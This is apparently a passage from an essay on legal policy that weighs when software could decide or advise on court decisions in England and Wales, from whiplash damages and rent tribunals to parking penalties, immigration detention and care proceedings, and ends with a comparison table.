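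Departure rates are easy to misread. A judge who agrees with the software 99% of the time may be careless, or the software may be adding up rent accurately. A target for disagreement would encourage judges to overrule sound recommendations. A high rate of agreement is more worrying in cases like Tom's, where two careful judges would often disagree. The rate is much more informative when the court knows how often the software is wrong. If audits find mistakes in 2% of recommendations and judges reject only 0.5%, the judges must be missing at least three-quarters of the mistakes.

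A court could test whether its judges are making real decisions by giving them invented files with known errors, such as a locksmith's bill recorded as rent or a late benefit payment counted as arrears. The files should look like ordinary work and arrive on a busy day, because judges who know they are taking a test will read more carefully. If judges miss most of the errors, the court should give them more time or fewer cases, and stop showing them recommendations until they catch more.

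## Applying the tests to other decisions, from injury damages to taking a child into care

Courts can't give every case a judge with the time, the facts and the power to reach a different result. The questions that separate Tom's case from Maya's can help to ration judges' time in other kinds of case: how much choice the law leaves, how much harm a wrong decision could do, whether an appeal could undo it, what happens if someone stays silent, and whether a human could decide otherwise.

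### Injury damages

Vos's standard example of a decision that suits a machine is the amount of compensation for a personal injury. In his April 2026 speech, he cited support from a group of French academics at the legal think tank Le Club des Juristes. Their report, *Intelligence artificielle et justice civile*, recommended considering algorithmic systems, including AI, for compensation cases such as personal injury. By Vos's account, they thought the assessment was largely mechanical once the software could consult every relevant recent ruling. The recommendation does not specify whether the software would advise a judge or replace one, and it does not distinguish minor injuries from severe ones.

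England and Wales already use a fixed table for minor whiplash injuries from road accidents, set by the Whiplash Injury Regulations 2021. Compensation depends on how long the injury lasts, up to two years, and ministers raised the amounts by about 15% for accidents from 31 May 2025. An injury lasting nine months is now worth about £965, and one lasting a day longer is worth about £1,520. That jump is as arbitrary as the Ground 8 threshold, but a person who falls on the wrong side of it loses about £550 rather than her home.

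A machine could safely read the amount from the table once a medical expert had estimated how long the injury would last. The regulations let a judge increase that amount by no more than 20%, and only in exceptional cases. If an insurer doesn't respond to a claim in the official online system, the system treats the insurer as having accepted liability. This is reasonable because insurers employ people to answer claims.

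The table is not enough for the many people who hurt something else in the same accident. In *Hassam v Rabot* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a judge should add the table's figure to ordinary compensation for the other injury, then make a deduction if both sums cover the same suffering. Suppose a claimant would get £965 for her neck and £3,000 for her knee. If both injuries kept her awake on the same nights, the judge might reduce the total from £3,965 to £3,500. No formula sets the deduction, but a machine could estimate it, and an appeal could correct a mistake of a few hundred pounds.

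A life-changing injury is very different. Suppose Priya, who is 30, is paralysed in a car crash and will need care for 40 years. If her care costs £150,000 a year, she needs a lump sum of about £5.4 million, assuming her investments grow by 0.5% a year after inflation, the rate the government currently sets for these calculations. If the court decides that she can manage without a carer at night and allows only £120,000 a year, she gets about £4.3 million. If she does need the night carer, the money will run out when she is 61.

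The arithmetic is easy. Strictly speaking, the judge has no discretion, because the law entitles Priya to full compensation. But the judge has to decide which medical experts to believe, what work she might have done and what kind of life her care should make possible. The court can order annual payments for life instead of a lump sum, which removes the need to guess when she will die, but someone still has to decide how much care she needs. She can appeal promptly, but if the estimate turns out 20 years later to have been too low, she usually can't reopen the award.

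Priya might still choose a machine if it was more accurate and saved her a two-year wait, but someone with a serious brain injury may be unable to make that choice. English law already requires a judge to approve a settlement for a child, or for an adult who lacks the mental capacity to conduct the case, even when both sides agree on the amount. A similar rule for machine awards would protect the claimants least able to spot a mistake.

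### Rent increases

A private tenant in England who objects to a rent increase can ask the First-tier Tribunal to set the rent. She must apply before the new rent starts and pay a £47 fee, according to Shelter's *Rent increases for private tenants*. If she does nothing, the increase takes effect. Shelter's *Challenging a rent increase* reports that only 1,532 tenants applied in 2024–25. At the time, the tribunal could set a higher rent than the landlord had asked for, and the landlord could respond with a no-grounds eviction. The Renters' Rights Act removed both risks. Tribunals made 166 market rent decisions in July 2026, up from 44 a year earlier, according to Landlord Today's *Rent tribunal cases surge as tenants grab power* (2026).

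In a dispute over a rent increase, the tribunal has to estimate what rent the home would fetch on the open market. The First-tier Tribunal (2026) decided one such case on 10 July, about a two-bedroom flat in St John's Wood, London. The landlord wanted to raise the rent from £2,700 a month to £2,925. His agent supplied average local rents per square metre. For a flat of 60 square metres, those averages imply a monthly rent of £2,870 across the NW8 postcode area, but £3,169 in the smaller area around the flat. A program estimating the rent would need some reason to prefer one area to the other.

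The judge and surveyor who decided the case relied partly on their own knowledge of the area. They thought the flat would be worth £2,975 in good condition, then deducted £125 for damp and mould, £25 for a broken intercom and £125 for the general state of the flat and furniture. That left £2,700, so the rent did not go up. Software could have proposed the same deductions from the photographs and documents, but another careful panel might have valued the mould at £75 or £200.

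Choosing evidence also takes judgment. Propertymark's *Early rent tribunal decision highlights the value of evidence and communication* describes a case in which the tribunal found the rents landlords had obtained for similar homes more persuasive than advertised rents. A program trained on property listings would learn what landlords ask for, which may be more than tenants pay.

AI has already helped a south London tenant, identified only as David, challenge a rent increase of £17.92 a month on his one-bedroom flat, according to *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* (Wilkins, 2026), an account of reporting by the publication London Centric. David looked up similar flats on the property website Zoopla and used AI to compile the evidence and draft his case. The tribunal reached its decision without the AI, finding that he was already paying too much and cutting his rent by about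 $279 a month, which would save him more than $3,300 a year. He might have won with the same evidence and no AI, but many tenants would not have brought a case without it.

A correct market rent can still force someone out. The government's *Guide to the Renters' Rights Act* describes tribunal challenges as protection against "backdoor eviction", in which a landlord demands an excessive rent to make a tenant leave, but landlords may still charge the market rent. Suppose Nadia pays £1,000 a month, can't afford more, and the tribunal finds that the market rent for her flat is £1,100. The tribunal can't set a lower rent on the grounds that she is poor. Property118's *Rent increase challenge rules spark court backlog fears* (2026) explains that the tribunal can delay the increase by up to two months for hardship, which would save her up to £200.

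If Nadia then falls £100 further behind every month, she will reach the mandatory eviction threshold after 33 months, although her landlord could ask for a discretionary order much sooner. She is more likely to move out before anyone goes to court. A human panel could do almost nothing to prevent that, so it would help her mainly by getting the rent right.

Tribunals often reduce the increases that tenants challenge. Landlords asked for an average of 9.8% and got 5.8%, according to *Tribunals reduce landlord rent increases by 40% on average* (Loc, 2026). But many more tenants may soon apply. Tom Loosemore, who helped set up the UK's Government Digital Service, predicts in *Why the Government’s flagship rent policy won’t survive contact with AI* (2026) that personal AI agents will handle almost the whole application. He says a decision takes more than four months on average, during which the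 tenant pays the old rent. On his figures, a typical rise is about £60 a month, so a tenant with a hopeless case could save £240 in rent for a £47 fee.

The government plans to move the first decision on rent from the tribunal to the Valuation Office, part of the tax authority. Its announcement, *Stronger protections and greater confidence for renters*, promises a "digital-first service" but does not say that software will set rents. An automated first valuation would be fairly safe if tenants like Nadia could have a person reconsider it and kept paying the old rent in the meantime, as they do now.

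### Parking penalties

A council parking penalty is already almost automatic. A camera can record a car at a school entrance, read its number plate and match it to the registered keeper. A photograph usually settles the factual question of whether the car was there.

However, councils may cancel a penalty at any stage. Suppose Carol, the cleaner, stops in a restricted bay because a client has collapsed, and gets a £70 penalty. The camera correctly records where she parked, but the council will learn of the emergency only if she challenges the penalty. If the council refuses to cancel it, she can appeal to an independent adjudicator. Under regulations made in 2022 for England, an adjudicator who finds no legal ground for allowing the appeal can still recommend that the council cancel the penalty for compelling reasons. The council must consider the recommendation but can reject it, so Carol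 could persuade the adjudicator and still have to pay.

Carol may not think an appeal is worth the trouble. Drivers usually pay half if they pay within 14 days. If she thinks she has an even chance of winning, she can pay £35 now or appeal and risk paying £70, which costs the same on average. A low payment rate is therefore better evidence about unfairness than a low appeal rate, though both are weak evidence.

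If she ignores the letters, the council can raise the charge to £105 and register the debt with a court. She would owe about £425 after adding a registration fee of about £10 and the £310 that enforcement agents can charge for a letter and a visit. But if she never received the council's notice, she can sign a statement saying so within 21 days of the court's order, and the process goes back to an earlier stage. She doesn't need to prove she had a good defence. A machine can issue penalties under these rules, as long as a person considers challenges like hers and checks the case before anyone takes her van.

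### Immigration detention

Detention can also begin without a judge. Under the Immigration Act 1971, Home Office officials may detain someone while they arrange her removal or decide whether she can enter the UK. The law sets no fixed time limit for most adults. Since *Hardial Singh* (1983), courts have held that the Home Office may detain someone awaiting removal for only a reasonable period, and must release her if it becomes clear that it can't remove her within that time.

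An official deciding whether to hold someone in immigration detention has to consider how likely removal is, whether she would disappear if released, and what detention would do to her health. Software might predict the first two quite well. But the law allows officials to detain her without requiring it, so someone still has to decide whether a 20% risk that she disappears justifies locking her up.

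An American case shows how software can narrow that choice. In *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), a federal judge in New York considered evidence that immigration officers had almost stopped releasing people after the agency changed its risk-assessment software to stop recommending release. Officers still made the decisions. The judge ordered the agency to assess people individually.

A detained person's silence should count for very little here, because they may speak no English and have no lawyer. In many UK cases, the Home Office must refer the detention to a tribunal after four months, even if the person has never asked for bail. That is a long time to wait for an impartial person to look at a case. The tribunal also can't release someone who is due for removal within 14 days unless the Home Secretary agrees.

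The gravity scale that worked for eviction fails for detention, because a month in detention falls well short of the scale's one-year threshold. Detention might do less lasting damage than losing a home, but no court can give the month back, and a state that locks someone up owes that person more than a correct calculation. Loss of liberty should therefore count as high gravity, whatever its length. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights similarly entitles every detained person to a speedy court ruling on whether the detention is lawful.

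### Decisions about children

In June 2023, Vos said people were unlikely ever to accept machines making "intensely personal decisions relating to the welfare of children". He expected confidence to grow much faster in commercial and compensation disputes (Montgomery, 2023, *AI machines 'could soon make legally binding decisions' in UK*). By his Durham speech in May 2025, he had softened his view on custody and other decisions. He accepted that some people might even prefer a machine to decide when to end someone's life.

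Vos had changed his forecast of what people would accept, but that doesn't settle whether they would be right to accept it. His April 2026 speech gives another reason for the forecast to change, since he thinks younger people are less hostile than older lawyers to quick, cheap decisions by machines.

The case for a machine is easiest to make when two separated parents disagree about where their child should live. Each may suspect that the judge prefers mothers, fathers, or the parent who seems more upset. A machine could ignore a parent's manner and apply the same standard to both. It could also decide sooner, which matters because a year is a third of a three-year-old's life. If both homes are suitable, a quick decision may help the child more than a slightly better one.

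But the child can't consent to a machine deciding her case. The law makes her welfare the court's paramount consideration, and her parents can't agree to set that aside to save time. Her own wishes matter too, and a frightened child may tell a person something she wouldn't tell a machine. Some children might find a machine easier to talk to, so this needs testing. Vos also suggested at Durham that in cases about children or the end of life, acceptance of a decision may depend less on whether it was right than on whether society can empathise with the outcome.

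Taking a child into care is graver, because the state is asking to remove her from her family. Under the Children Act 1989, a court in England or Wales must first find that the child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm because of the care she is getting or because she is beyond her parents' control. It must then decide whether a care order would be best for her. A model might predict future harm better than a judge, but a prediction can't settle how much risk justifies separating a family, or how far parents may depart from what most people consider a good upbringing.

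A mistake can also become permanent. In *Webster v Norfolk County Council* (2009), a court had removed three children after doctors concluded that someone had deliberately injured one of them, and other families had adopted them. New medical evidence later suggested that the child's fractures might have come from scurvy, but the Court of Appeal refused to undo the adoptions, partly because the children had been settled for years. Humans made every decision in that case, and software that listed scurvy as a possible cause at the start might have kept the family together. That is a strong argument for giving judges better tools, but it leaves open who should decide when the medical evidence is clear and the right outcome is still uncertain.

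People who don't respond are better protected in care cases than in debt cases. If a parent doesn't come to court, perhaps because she was too ill or afraid to open a letter, the council can't obtain a care order by default. The judge still needs evidence of harm, and the child has a separate representative.

### How the decisions compare

The last column gives the arrangement that seems to fit each decision best, assuming that the machine has passed proper tests:

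| Decision | Choice or judgment involved | Gravity | Can an appeal undo it? | Effect of silence | Could a human decide otherwise? | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor whiplash award | Very little | Low | Yes | The insurer accepts liability | Only slightly | A machine, with an appeal to a judge |
| Award for a life-changing injury | A lot of judgment about care and future work | High | Only if the appeal is prompt | A judge still has to assess the amount | Yes, on the evidence | A judge, using a machine to calculate and check |
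| Market rent | Some judgment about value | Medium, or high if the tenant has to leave | Mostly, unless she has moved | The increase takes effect | Not because the tenant is poor | A machine at first, then a person if she objects |
| Council parking penalty | Little at first, then a power to cancel | Low, unless enforcement follows | Yes | The charge grows | The council can, but an adjudicator may only recommend mercy | A machine, then a person if the driver objects |
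| Immigration detention | A lot | High | It can end detention but not restore lost time | Detention continues until a review | Usually | An official, with a prompt review by a judge |
| Where a child lives after separation | A lot | High | Partly | The judge must still consider the child's welfare | Yes | A judge |
| Taking a child into care | A lot | High | Sometimes, but rarely after adoption | The judge still needs evidence | Yes | A judge |

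Some of these answers are open to dispute. People who would let a machine set Priya's compensation tend to see her future care needs as a fact, which the most accurate assessor should determine. Those who want a judge may accept that a machine would forecast her needs better, but think that how independently she should be able to live is partly a choice. Briggs's list of grave matters doesn't settle the question because it doesn't mention serious injury.

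The disagreement about rent is over which consequences count as part of the decision. If the tribunal's job is only to measure the market, an accurate machine could do it, and Nadia's poverty is a problem for housing policy. Someone who counts the loss of her home as a consequence of the tribunal's figure would want a person to set it, but a human decision-maker would need more power than the law now gives the tribunal to prevent that loss.

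Custody is harder because both parents might freely choose to have a machine decide. If the case is a dispute between two adults, there is good reason to let them. But if the decision is chiefly about the child, her parents' consent can't be enough, even when the machine would probably reach the same answer as a judge.
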